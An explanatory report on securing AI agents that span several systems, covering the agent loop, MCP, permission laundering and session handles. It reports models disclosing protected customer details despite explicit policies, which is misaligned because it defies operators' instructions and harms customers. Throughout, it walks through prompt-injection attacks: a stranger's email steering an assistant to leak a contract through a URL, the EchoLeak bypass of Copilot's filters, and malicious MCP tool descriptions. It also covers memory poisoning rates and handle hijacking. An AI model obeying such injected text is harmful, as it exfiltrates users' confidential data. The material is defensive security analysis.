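# Securing AI conversations that span several systems, and recording what the agent accessed

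## What happens in an AI conversation that uses several systems

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, requesting actions from other computer systems and reading the results until the task is done. Companies connect agents to mailboxes, document stores, customer databases and the web, and one conversation may draw on all of them. Whoever runs the agent has to stop information from passing through it to people with no right to it. They also need a record of what the agent read and sent that is good enough to work out later what happened. Both are old problems in computer security, but agents make them harder because they carry what they read in one system into their requests to the next.

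### A model without memory

A language model takes in text and produces text, and it retains nothing between one call and the next. When a chat assistant seems to remember what the user wrote ten minutes ago, the application has sent the earlier messages again along with the new one. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, calls the interface stateless because the developer always sends the full history. The guide adds that the earlier replies need not have come from Claude, since the application can write them itself. The model therefore has only the text the application sends, and no memory of the conversation to check that text against.

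A model's context is the text it receives at a given step. It includes the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the results of earlier tool calls. Every model has a context window, which is the limit on how much text it can handle in one call.

Some providers store the conversation history for the developer. OpenAI offers a conversation object that holds messages, tool calls and tool outputs, which an application can resume in a later session or on another device. Anthropic has a trial feature that keeps a thread for a much shorter time. The thread expires five minutes after the last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use. These features don't give the model a memory. When a developer links each response to the previous one instead of resending everything, OpenAI still bills all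 the earlier text as input. For a security team, the practical difference is that the provider may now also hold a copy of whatever the agent read.

A conversation is the single thread of messages that the user sees and may return to days later. A session is one bounded run of model and tool calls that serves the conversation. Resuming a conversation on Thursday can therefore start a new session whose context includes an email the agent read on Monday.

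### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, described how the loop works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which he helps to build. Reduced to its steps, it goes like this:

1. The application assembles the context and sends it to the model.
2. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, which names a tool and supplies its inputs.
3. If the model has requested a tool call, the application executes it.
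4. The application adds the request and its result to the context and goes back to step 1.

The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another request.

The model only produces text that amounts to "run this tool with these inputs", and ordinary software then accesses the mailbox or the database. Software can therefore inspect, refuse or record a request between the second step and the third. Most proposed defences for agents work at that point or just after it, when the result comes back.

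In the fourth step, information moves into the model's context. In Bolin's example, the model outputs a request to read a project's README file. The file's text is then added to the end of the context under the same identifier as the request, and the earlier content stays unchanged. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls before it answers the user, so the context may grow very long. When the context nears its length limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction. The shorter version includes an encrypted item that represents the model's understanding of what came before. An investigator who has only the compacted context can't read that item and would need a separate record to find out what the agent had accessed.

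### Connecting the agent to other systems

Developers used to build each connection between a model and a data source by hand. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the security literature, notes that M model providers and N data sources require M × N connectors. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which appeared in late 2024, replaces these with one shared format. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* described it as an open standard for linking data sources to AI tools. It has since spread widely. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* reported more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits that implement MCP, and more than 950 servers in Claude's directory.

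In MCP, the host is the application in which the user works. The host runs a separate client for each connected system, and each client talks to exactly one server, which offers that system's tools and data. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), makes it a design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. The full history stays with the host. This is sensible for privacy, since a calendar service doesn't need access to someone's contracts. However, it also means that after the mailbox server delivers an email, it can't detect what the agent does next. Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions from the standard in July 2026, so each request reaches a server with no built-in link to the one before.

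A server still has to decide whether to answer, usually by checking an access token, a credential that lets its holder use a system within stated permissions. (AI companies also use "token" for a fragment of text that a model processes.) IETF's *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), a draft from the body that writes internet standards, gives the example of someone who lets a printing service fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site without giving it her password. She signs in with a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service its own token. An MCP server works in much the same way. In the sample code of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, a guide for Python developers, a token carries permission to read notes, and the server checks it on every request. If the token is missing or invalid, the server refuses the request before any tool runs.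 The Model Context Protocol (2025) rules also require a server to accept only tokens issued for that server.

The same rules leave authorization optional, so operators decide whether to use these checks. The security firm Knostic searched for MCP servers on the public internet and found more than 1,800 without authentication enabled, according to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025).

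A valid token shows that its holder may make a request, but not what prompted the request. An agent may be acting on text written by a stranger. Prompt injection is text in data the agent reads that the model treats as an instruction. Errico and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that opens a ticket where the customer's description of the fault contains a request to gather internal logs and upload them to an outside address. The attacker needs no password, only a way to put text where the agent will read it. Gaire and colleagues list documents, emails and the outputs of other tools as places where such text can be hidden.

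The weakness arises because instructions and data reach the model in the same stream of text. Passages in the stream are labelled by rank, and Bolin lists four ranks for Codex, from the system's own messages at the top down to the model's earlier replies. But the labels only indicate how much weight the model should give each passage. They don't prevent it from acting on a sentence in an email. Errico and colleagues go further, saying that agents cannot reliably tell legitimate operational information from malicious instructions. All three work for companies in the security or MCP business, so their account of the danger should be read with some caution. The mechanism itself is not in much doubt, however, and Gaire's academic survey describes it in similar terms.

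Audit logs are much older than AI agents. The *audit log* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines one as a chronological record of system activities, including accesses and operations in a given period. A typical line gives an account, an object, a time and an outcome. NIST's separate definition of an audit trail is more demanding and requires a record sufficient to reconstruct the sequence of events around an operation, from start to result. A company can have a good audit log in each of its systems and still lack an audit trail for a conversation that used all of them.

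### A contract renewal in five calls

Suppose a sales manager asks her company's assistant to prepare a customer's contract renewal. She is allowed to read her own mailbox, the contract and the customer's contact records, and the assistant uses access tokens she has approved. It can also fetch web pages. Before the first tool call, the context contains the developer's instructions, the tool descriptions and her request.

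| Call | What the assistant does | What the result adds to the context |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches her mailbox for messages about the renewal | A list of senders, dates and subject lines |
| 2 | Opens one of those messages, an email from outside the company | The full email, including a passage addressed to the assistant |
| 3 | Opens the confidential contract | The contract, with its prices and terms |
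| 4 | Reads 40 contact records from the customer database | Names, job titles, email addresses and phone numbers |
| 5 | Fetches an outside web address that carries part of the contract | Whatever the outside site sends back |

The search in call 1 returns the outside email because it mentions the renewal. Most of the email is ordinary, but one passage is addressed to the assistant rather than the manager. It describes visiting an outside website and sending it some of the contract's terms as a step in preparing the renewal. A model may well ignore such a passage, but nothing in the loop guarantees this, and the example assumes that the model complies.

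Calls 3 and 4 look the same as they would if the email had never arrived, because the assistant needs the current contract to draft a new one and needs to know whom to address. After call 3, however, the stranger's text and the company's confidential terms are in the same context, and the model processes them together at every later step.

Call 5 sends part of the contract outside the company, although it has the form of a read. The assistant requests a web page using an address that contains text from the contract, and the site receives the entire address before it returns the page. The page then enters the context, which gives the outsider a second opportunity to put text in front of the model. Errico and colleagues describe the same arrangement with three systems, one supplying the instructions, one holding the private data and one receiving it.

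The application sends the same items to the model repeatedly. If the model requests one tool at a time, the five tool calls take six model calls, the last of which produces the draft. The manager's request is in all six, the outside email in four, the contract in three, and the contact records in two. If the manager comes back on Thursday and asks for a shorter second paragraph, the application sends all of this again, unless compaction has shortened it. That includes the email, so the passage addressed to the assistant can influence a session in which nobody opened the mailbox.

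The manager may see only a competent draft. How much she learns about the five calls depends on how much of the loop her application displays. Her permissions may have allowed each call, even though together the calls disclosed confidential terms to a stranger.

### The same records in a single query

Now suppose she skips the assistant and looks up the same 40 records in the customer database herself. Her account is the only requester, the set of records is the only resource, and the only decision is whether her role allows her to read them. The database has all the information needed to make that decision. Its audit log entry, which lists her account, the records, the time and the outcome, is a fair description of the whole event.

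Call 4 can send the database exactly the same query under her authority, and the database may log nearly the same line, but that line now captures much less of what happened. A model wrote the query instead of her, working from a context that by then included a stranger's email. The records go beyond her screen into that context, where any later call can use them. The database also answers call 4 before anyone has decided on call 5.

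A conventional program that moves data between systems is easier to check than an agent. Its developer specifies in advance which records go where, and a reviewer can trace each path in the code before the program runs. Errico and colleagues point out that nobody can determine an agent's exact sequence of tool calls beforehand, because it depends on what the agent reads along the way. They regard this as what makes agents useful, since the user wants the agent to find another approach when one fails. A company can still limit what an agent can do by limiting its tools. Without the ability to fetch outside addresses, the assistant couldn't have made call 5, but it also couldn't have looked anything up on the customer's website, which someone preparing a renewal might reasonably want it to do.

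## Why permitted requests can add up to a forbidden disclosure

In the contract renewal, the manager had the right to read everything the assistant read, and her company lets the assistant fetch web pages, but the contract's terms still reached a stranger. *ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of failure "permission laundering". In its opening example, which involves no stranger, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks from the web, summarises the two together and emails the summary to a distribution list. The agent has permission for each call, but salary figures meant only for internal use are now in an outgoing email.

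### The argument and its premises

Three claims lead to this result:

1. Each system checks only the request it receives.
2. The agent carries content from one system to the next.
3. Content the agent reads can change what it does next.

If they hold, a sequence of requests can break a rule that no single request breaks.

The file store that answers call 3 checks whether the manager may read the contract, and the customer database that answers call 4 checks whether her role covers the contact records. The relevant rule, that contract terms stay inside the company, concerns movement between two systems, so neither system includes it in its permissions. The website in call 5 belongs to the stranger and will accept any data sent to it.

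Call 5 does break the rule on its own for an observer who recognises the contract text in the address. But whether the address is forbidden depends on where that text came from, and the wording may not show this. Similar words might appear in the customer's public price list, and the model may have reworded the contract. The claim that no single request breaks a rule therefore holds only for rules that the receiving system has the information to apply. A checkpoint that tracked the origin of text could block call 5.

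The application adds every result to the context, so the agent loop always carries data from one call to the next. Nothing leaves until the model copies some of the contract into the inputs of another call, but agents need to do this kind of copying to get work done. For example, to address a renewal to the right person, an agent has to copy a name from the database into a document elsewhere.

The manager also relies on the assistant to change course when needed, for example to look up a subsidiary mentioned in the contract. The same flexibility lets the email in call 2 trigger call 5. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that agents increasingly discover and combine tools as they work, and may do so across organisational, data and trust boundaries. The salary example shows that a disclosure doesn't require this flexibility, since a careless agent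 can cause one just by carrying data between systems. But when content can steer the agent, an outsider can choose which data leaves and where it goes.

To measure how often models complete such sequences, Jiang and colleagues wrote 56 adversarial tasks in which restricted data could reach a forbidden destination. They ran five models on each task three times, with working tools. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded in 25% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 68% (Claude Sonnet 4) of runs. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because newer models have since replaced all five and the researchers built the tasks to stress-test their own defence. As evidence that the problem exists outside the laboratory, they cite ChainFuzzer, a testing tool whose developers reported 365 multi-tool vulnerabilities across 19 of the 20 real agent applications they examined.

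### The same calls in another order

Only three of the five calls affect whether the contract leaks: opening the email, opening the contract and fetching the outside address. The assistant could make them in a different order.

| Order | What the context contains when the assistant fetches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Email, contract, fetch | The stranger's text and the contract | The disclosure in the example |
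| Contract, email, fetch | The stranger's text and the contract | The same disclosure |
| Email, fetch, contract | The stranger's text | No contract to send yet, though the assistant could send details from the mailbox |
| Contract, fetch, email | The contract | The stranger's text arrives too late to affect the fetch |
| Fetch first, then the others | Neither | Nothing to send |

The fetch comes after both the email and the contract in two of the six orders, both covered by the last row. The manager's permissions are the same in all six, and so are the log entries in each system, apart from their times. An ordinary list of permissions doesn't account for order, so a company that relies on one has to allow all six orders or take away a tool.

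The harmless orders stay harmless only if the conversation ends there. After "contract, fetch, email", the context contains both the contract and the stranger's text, so any later fetch, including one on Thursday, has the same problem as call 5. Fetching first also carries some risk, because the returned page may contain its own passage addressed to the assistant.

### Counting the flows

If an agent can read from and write to each of *n* systems, it can move data from any of them to any of the other *n* − 1, which makes *n*(*n* − 1) possible flows. Three systems give 6 flows and ten give 90. Each direction counts separately because copying a contact from the database into an email is different from copying an email into the database.

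Administrators usually grant permissions one system at a time. For ten systems, they might review 20 permissions, one to read and one to write for each. Together, those permissions allow 90 data flows from one system to another, which nobody has reviewed. Connecting an eleventh system adds 2 permissions and 20 flows.

"Write" has to include anything that delivers text to the system, such as a search query or the web address in call 5. The renewal involves four systems: the mailbox, the file store, the customer database and the web. Full access to all four would allow 12 flows. If the assistant can only read the first three, and we ignore the search terms it sends them, 3 flows remain, all of which end outside the company. The formula therefore gives an upper limit on how many flows someone would have to review, but it is a poor measure of danger, which depends much more on where the flows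 end.

### Injection, aggregation and forwarding

Three quite different things can go wrong in these flows, and a defence against one may do nothing for the others.

Injected instructions caused the disclosure in the renewal, where an outsider's text led the assistant to do something the manager hadn't asked for.

Aggregation can happen without an attacker. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that prepares a weekly expense report. Its tools return a restaurant charge, a lunch in the calendar, a contact card for a recruiter at a competitor, and a search for "non-compete validity". The assistant concludes that the employee may be looking for another job, and puts this in a report that goes to his manager. The paper defines the problem by three conditions: the conclusion is sensitive, no single tool result supports it, and some combination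 of at least two results does.

They built 1,000 synthetic tasks that met these conditions and gave them to six agents. On average, the agents completed 98.0% of the tasks and disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. Every tool result needed for the work also contained a fragment of the sensitive information, so the agents were almost certain to collect the fragments. The researchers say the benchmark doesn't estimate how often such disclosures happen in practice. It does show that models good enough to finish the work were poor at leaving out an inference nobody had requested.

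The flow count doesn't capture aggregation, because it counts only pairs. Ten sources can form 1,013 different combinations of two or more, and any combination might reveal something that no single source in it does. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025) extends the problem to several agents, each holding a table that means little alone. One table might match customer numbers to names, and another the same numbers to products.

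In forwarding, one tool receives what another returned, although the user didn't intend to share it. Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Claws in Plain Sight* that permission to see information isn't permission to send it anywhere. They asked five model configurations to prepare a product offer for a fictional customer, using a tool call. The context included the customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, and a memo claiming that the offer required them. In 90 of the 120 sessions, an explicit policy also restricted the use of these details, but the models still included protected details in 40 of those 90.

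Across the 120 sessions, disclosure ranged from 20.8% for one model to 75.0% for another. The strictest policy wording prevented all disclosure by both DeepSeek configurations, but the three Claude configurations still disclosed details in 8 of 18 sessions. The samples are small, and the experiment captured the calls locally instead of sending them. The variation between models is probably the more useful result, since a written privacy instruction that a company relies on may stop working when the model changes.

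The memo in that experiment is a kind of injected instruction, so the categories overlap somewhat, but an agent can also forward data without one. *ToolMinimize* (2026) identifies over-sharing in tool calls as the most pervasive privacy threat it considers, occurring mainly through free-text fields such as queries and notes. It treats aggregation as a separate threat and leaves prompt injection to other defences.

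Forwarding and aggregation can also combine, as in Gurung, Gella and colleagues' *MosaicLeaks* (2026). The researchers gave agents 1,001 research tasks, most of which alternated between private company documents and the web. A second model saw only the agent's web searches and tried to infer private facts from them. In one example, an agent searches twice for a grocery company's online traffic growth in 2020, then searches for the year in which something else stood at 15%. No single search reveals that the company's traffic grew by 15%, but an observer who sees all three can infer it. One small model leaked private information in 34.0% of tasks before the researchers trained it to leak less. Training for accuracy alone made leakage worse, which makes sense because more specific searches usually work better. These tasks were also a deliberate stress test, and they assumed an observer who saw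 every search.

A filter that removes suspicious instructions from incoming email might have prevented the contract disclosure, but the expense report and the grocery searches contained no such instructions to remove.

### The lethal trifecta

For injected instructions, the best-known warning comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. Willison, a software developer who also coined the term "prompt injection", identifies three capabilities that are dangerous together:

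- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning text or images that an attacker can control
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

An agent with all three can read an attacker's text, follow its instructions to find private data, and send that data out. The assistant in the renewal gets private data from the file store and the customer database, is exposed to untrusted text through the mailbox, and can send data out through web access. A single tool can also provide all three. Willison cites a GitHub server for MCP that could read public issues written by anyone, open private code repositories, and publicly propose code changes. He also criticizes MCP more broadly for encouraging people to mix tools from different sources. Each supplier can secure its own product, but only the user sees which products are combined.

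The trifecta is a good quick test because you can apply it without knowing what the agent will do. But it is coarse because it ignores order, so all six orders in the table fail it. It also concerns theft by an attacker, so it doesn't help with the expense report, where nobody was attacking. He advises avoiding the combination entirely, and he scorns products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying until an attack gets through.

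EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, had all three parts. Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case from published research by Aim Labs, which discovered the vulnerability. An outsider sent the employee an ordinary-looking email containing text meant for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal material and wrote an answer that included a reference to an outside address. The software displaying the answer automatically sent that address a request containing confidential data, without the employee clicking on anything.

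Copilot already had a filter for injected instructions, a filter for outside links and a list restricting which sites its display could contact. Researchers at Aim Labs got past all three. They reported the problem to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft deployed a fix in May, and both companies published details on 11 June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against customers.

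Reddy and Gujral's description of EchoLeak as the first real-world exploit of its kind in a production system seems too strong. Willison lists demonstrations of data theft against commercial assistants going back to ChatGPT in April 2023, and says that vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. EchoLeak was also a demonstration by researchers, not a known theft. It is valuable mainly because the details are public and the product was in wide business use. It also shows that data can leave through several components working together, since Copilot wrote text that caused another program to send the data.

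The untrusted content can come from a tool as well as from an email. As soon as a host connects to an MCP server, it adds the server's tool descriptions to the model's context. *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history*, by the security firm Trail of Bits, demonstrates an attack in which a malicious description waits for a common phrase to appear in the conversation, then leads the model to send all of it to the server, including results from other tools.

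MCP's design keeps the conversation with the host, and the malicious server obtained the history without breaking that design. The model sent the history as the input to a tool call, and tools normally receive input this way. The user may have connected the server for an ordinary task such as spell-checking. Trail of Bits notes that the theft could continue for weeks or months, as long as the tool remained installed.

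### Permissions that depend on past access

In 1989, Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* described a model in which permissions depend on what a person has already accessed. It formalised a rule that British financial firms were already obliged to follow. Under this rule, an analyst who has seen one oil company's confidential plans must not see a competitor's, but may still advise a bank.

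The model keeps a separate dataset for each client company and groups competing clients into conflict-of-interest classes. A new analyst can open any dataset, but opening one blocks him from the others in its class. Once he opens Oil Company A's dataset, the system refuses him Oil Company B's. He can still open Bank A's because banks are in a different class. If he had opened Oil Company B's first, the system would refuse him Oil Company A's instead.

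Such a system can't work without a record of access. Brewer and Nash describe this record as a table with a row for each person and a column for each file. The system marks a cell whenever it grants a request. They argue that the leading military model of the time, which gave people and files fixed labels, couldn't do the same job. If a colleague falls ill and the firm wants the analyst to cover a second oil company, the analyst's label doesn't show whether he has already read the first company's files.

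This rule about reading leaves a gap, which the model closes with a rule about writing. Suppose one analyst can read Oil Company A and Bank A, and another can read Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies oil data into the bank's dataset, the second will see both oil companies' information without opening a forbidden file. The writing rule therefore bars anyone from writing to one company's dataset if they can read confidential information in another's. It exempts information disguised well enough to hide which company it concerns.

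In the renewal, the rule about writing would stop call 5. The assistant can read the contract, so it couldn't write to the web, regardless of what was in the email. The rule would also stop an innocent search that mentioned the customer's name. The assistant could save a draft in the customer's own folder if it had read nothing confidential about anyone else. But a mailbox search can easily return messages from several customers, and after that the assistant couldn't save the draft anywhere. Kessler (1992) made a similar complaint in *On the Chinese Wall Model* about the original model, in which a subject could write to only one object, and only early on.

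With an agent, we must also decide whose access history should count. Brewer and Nash tracked history by person, because otherwise an analyst could open one oil company's files in one program and its competitor's in another. The assistant mixes the stranger's text with the contract in its context, so tracking history by session seems better. The manager could then open a new session for her web research, but this only works if the new session starts without the old text.

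### When text waits in memory

Many assistants now have a memory, a store of notes that the application keeps between sessions. At the end of a session, software saves facts and preferences that seem worth keeping. At the start of a later session, it retrieves the notes that seem relevant and adds them to the context.

Suppose the outside email arrives in March, and the assistant saves a note that the manager likes a certain website to check renewal terms. In June she asks for another customer's renewal. The assistant retrieves the note, opens the new contract and contacts the site. Nobody has opened the mailbox in that session, and the email may no longer exist. Fetching before reading the email was harmless in March, but that order offers no protection in June.

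In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often an attack planted in one session succeeds in a later one. They ran an agent through sequences of ordinary office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each in a new session with an empty context. Early in each sequence, they added an attacker's text to one tool result and changed nothing after that, so the text could affect later sessions only through memory. The main test used GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, on 93 sequences of 3 to 35 sessions.

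| Test | Runs in which the attacker's goal was met in a later session |
|---|---|
| Plain attack text | 14.5% (Mem0) to 45.7% (A-MEM) |
| Text refined automatically for each memory system | 30.1% (Graphiti) to 71.0% (A-MEM) |
| Mixed tasks, after about 50 harmless conversations | 0% (Letta) to 45.2% (Memora) |

Four of the five systems stored the plain text in some form almost every time, but later retrieval and use varied. A-MEM retrieved it in 90% of later sessions, and the agent acted on it in 23% of those, or about 21% of all later sessions. Graphiti retrieved it in 33%, and the agent acted on it in about 8% of all later sessions. A long harmless history reduced the danger because other memories competed for retrieval, but with Memora the attack still worked at least once in nearly half the runs.

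When an agent retrieved the text and acted on it, the memory system could also save a record of that action as a new note. In A-MEM, about 40% of the retrievals in the plain test involved one of these new notes, so deleting the original note would not have been enough. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) makes the related point that removing a malicious email does not remove any memory it has already planted.

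Other results depend heavily on the model and on how the memory works. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid text in documents such as news articles and legal filings to make an assistant store a false memory about its user. GPT-5.5 stored it in up to 99.8% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 false memories intended to affect an agent's actions. When a separate program managed retrieval, the full attack, from document to altered behaviour, succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of conversational tests, depending on the model.

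*MemPoison* (2026) found that planted memories shifted the answers of ten agents in 55% to 67% of cases. Memories written from tool results did more damage than those written from a user's own messages, which is a concern for agents connected to many systems. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents and found that the one that saved and loaded memories more freely was much easier to poison. That agent added its stored memory to its standing instructions at the start of every session, so a planted note was loaded automatically.

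The highest numbers warrant some caution. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that an earlier claim of over 95% success in planting memories came largely from idealised settings. The drop in *MemoryDojo* after a long harmless history supports that objection, though not for every memory system. The main difficulty for a company is that these rates apply to particular combinations of model and memory software, and a routine update can change either.

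### Ordinary software also chains requests

Neither separate checks nor carrying data between systems is new. Companies have for decades run programs such as payroll software, which reads salaries from one system and sends payments through another, with each system checking only its own request. Brewer and Nash wrote about indirect information flows in 1989.

With conventional interfaces, as Gaire and colleagues note, the developer determines how data flows between systems, while in MCP the model determines this from the context. Payroll software connected to ten systems might use five of the 90 possible flows between them, and a reviewer can list those five in advance. An agent might use any of the 90, and Jiang and colleagues point out that an unsafe flow often becomes visible only when it happens.

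Data can also redirect an agent. In a conventional program, the text on an employee's record doesn't decide which bank receives the payment, and developers treat it as a bug when input does take control. In SQL injection, for example, a database runs text from a web form as a command. Willison named prompt injection after it because both mix trusted and untrusted text. But developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. Reddy and Gujral note that checks on the structure of input don't solve prompt injection, because ordinary language has no fixed structure to check.

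If a company fixes the sequence of calls in advance and uses the model only to write the draft, its reviewers can check the flows much as they would for payroll software. An agent that chooses its own calls is closer to the analyst in Brewer and Nash's model, who remembers confidential information and decides what to look up next. Firms have long given such people wide access, but they can usually expect an analyst to realise that a stranger's email isn't an instruction from his employer. They can't yet be as confident that an agent will.

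## Who owns the session, and whose permissions the agent uses

A company that wants to limit an agent based on what it has already read must first decide which requests belong to the same session. It also needs to know whose permissions each request uses, because the manager's assistant can open the contract only by using her permission to read it. A database that receives a query for 40 contact records can't determine either from the query alone. It depends on how the software groups requests into sessions and on what the access tokens contain.

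### Four meanings of "session"

Apart from one bounded run of an agent's calls, engineers use "session" for at least four things, which begin and end at different times.

| What people call the session | Who controls it | When it ends in the contract renewal |
|---|---|---|
| The connection: an open link between the assistant's application and a server | The application and the server | When the manager closes the application or the network fails |
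| The stored state: what a server remembers between requests, such as a half-finished draft | The server | When the server deletes it |
| The login: the period in which systems accept her credentials | The service that issued them | When her token expires or an administrator revokes it |
| The conversation: the thread of messages on her screen | The manager and the application | When she stops coming back to it |

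When she returns on Thursday to ask for a shorter second paragraph, she continues Monday's conversation over a new connection and may have to sign in again. The document system may have deleted the draft in the meantime.

The opposite mismatch is more dangerous. If she has conversations open about two customers, the application may send the requests from both over one connection. A server that treats the connection as the conversation could then put one customer's terms into the other's draft, even with no attacker involved. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that hosts the Model Context Protocol (MCP), warns that two threads can end up sharing state and that instructions from one can influence the other. MCP's current rules therefore forbid servers to treat a shared connection as a sign that requests belong to the same conversation.

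### How MCP lost its session identifier

The version of MCP dated 25 November 2025 had its own sessions for servers reached over the web, described in Model Context Protocol's *Transports* (2025). When a client first connected, the server could reply with a session identifier, a long string that was supposed to be unique and hard to guess. The client then had to attach it to every later request. The server could end the session at any time, after which it answered "not found" and the client had to start a new one.

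Servers didn't have to issue a session identifier, and the standard never defined how long a session should last. *Sessionless MCP via Explicit State Handles* (Alexander, 2026), the proposal that removed sessions, reported that ChatGPT opened a new one for every tool call. Most desktop applications opened one at launch and kept it until the user quit, while web applications typically opened one per page load. A server's developer couldn't know which of these to expect. Calls 1 and 2 in the renewal both go to the mailbox server. They would belong to separate sessions if the application worked like ChatGPT, but a typical desktop application would put them in the same session as every other conversation the manager had that day.

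A session also gave the agent exactly one of each resource. In Alexander's example, an agent sends out several helpers to research products. They should all add to the same shopping cart, but each needs its own web browser, and no single session boundary allows both.

Few servers depended on the feature anyway. In a random sample of 1,000 open-source MCP servers, 90.0% did not use the identifier in their own code, and only 2.5% stored application data under it. An AI model classified the servers, so the small percentages are approximate, but the overall pattern is clear enough.

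The version of 28 July 2026 removed the identifier. Each request now carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. A server that needs to remember something issues a state handle, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary input. For example, to save its renewal in a document system, the assistant calls a tool named `create_draft`, and the server returns the handle `draft_7Qm2xV`. To add a paragraph, the assistant calls `add_text` with that handle and the new text. MCP itself does not define handles, so a handle looks like any other text in a tool's result.

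The change had some drawbacks. The maintainers dropped a request that listed long-running tasks because, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), servers couldn't limit the list safely without sessions. Some operators also lost a way to group their log entries. A team at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had first run its server without sessions and then adopted session identifiers just to see which clients were making which calls. To group log entries, Alexander recommends using the signed-in user's identity or an identifier attached to each request. The new version also standardizes the names of fields that can carry trace identifiers between systems.

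### State handle hijacking

A handle is only a name for some stored data, but a careless server can treat it as a key. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how this goes wrong. Applied to the manager's draft, the steps are:

1. The document server creates the draft for the manager and returns its handle.
2. She pastes part of the conversation into a support ticket, handle included, and a contractor reads the ticket.
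3. The contractor, who has a valid account of his own, calls a tool on the same server with her handle.
4. The server confirms that his token is valid and that the draft exists. It never checks whether the draft is his, and returns the customer's confidential terms.

The server performed two checks, and both passed. It left out the one that connects them.

The first remedy is to verify every request, because a check made when the draft was created doesn't establish who is requesting it now. The second is that a server with authorization must not accept possession of a handle as proof of identity.

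To apply both, the guidance recommends that servers store each item under a key that combines the user and the handle. The draft's key would be something like `manager:draft_7Qm2xV`. When the contractor presents the handle, the server looks for `contractor:draft_7Qm2xV` and finds nothing. The server has to take the user's name from the verified token, not from the tool's inputs, where the contractor could type "manager".

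A shared document needs a list of permitted users instead of a single owner. Alexander compares handles to the identifiers in Google Docs addresses, which often appear in browser histories and emails. Knowing an identifier isn't enough to open the document, because Google checks the reader's account against the document's permissions.

Handles should also be random and should expire. If the manager's draft were number 1042, anyone could try 1043. Alexander recommends at least 128 bits of randomness for servers that have no user accounts. At a billion guesses a second, finding one particular handle would then take about 5 × 10^21 years on average. But randomness only prevents guessing, so it wouldn't have stopped the contractor, who read the handle in a ticket. An expiry date would have stopped him only if the handle had expired before he used it.

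A server without accounts, though, can rely only on the handle's randomness and expiry for protection. Anyone who has the handle has access, as with an "anyone with the link" document. MCP makes authorization optional, so some operators will choose to run servers this way.

Binding also protects against the reverse attack. *New MCP Spec Opens Three New Attack Surfaces. Security, Get Ready* (Pik, 2026) notes that a malicious tool result can give the model a handle the attacker controls, so the agent works on the attacker's data instead of the user's. If the manager's assistant tried to save her renewal to a stranger's draft, a server that binds handles to users would refuse. The check doesn't help if the stranger has deliberately shared the draft with her.

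The email in call 2 is harder to deal with. If it led the manager's own assistant to open her draft, the server would receive the right handle with the right user. Binding stops one user from using another's handle, but it doesn't limit what an agent does with its own user's data.

### Are visible handles safer?

The maintainers argue that visible handles are better than hidden sessions even without the infrastructure savings. A model can see a handle, pass it from one tool to another, and keep several at once. The handle is part of the conversation's text, so it is still there when the manager reopens the thread on another device. Session identifiers needed separate storage, which almost no client provided. Large services such as GitHub and Stripe already used handles this way, with tools that return the number of a code change or a customer and accept it in later calls.

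Models can lose handles or copy them wrongly, though Alexander says current models carry them reliably and that compaction is the harder case. If compaction drops the handle, the draft still exists but the assistant can't find it. He suggests that servers offer a tool for listing a user's stored items, which again requires the server to know who the user is.

Pik objects that the change moves a credential into the conversation, where it can end up in a ticket, a chat message or a shared transcript. The old identifier travelled in a part of the request that never reached the model. The protocol's software could check that identifier, whereas each server's developer now has to write the check. Pik works for Backslash Security, which sells monitoring for employees' computers, and the article ends by recommending that kind of product.

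She overstates how safe the old arrangement was. In her comparison, session identifiers are bound to a user, a network address or an encrypted connection. Under the 2025 transport rules, servers were supposed to make identifiers hard to guess, but they didn't have to bind each one to a user. Alexander cites a flaw in the official Python software development kit, which routed requests by session identifier alone and didn't check that the signed-in user had opened the session. Anyone else with a valid login who obtained the identifier could take over the session.

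Her point about developers is stronger, and the Python flaw supports it. Correcting that kit could protect every server built on it, but no kit can do the same for handles because it can't identify which of a tool's inputs is a handle. Alexander acknowledges this and leaves a formal way of marking handles to future work. Until then, a company can test a server quite easily by creating an item as one user and requesting it as another.

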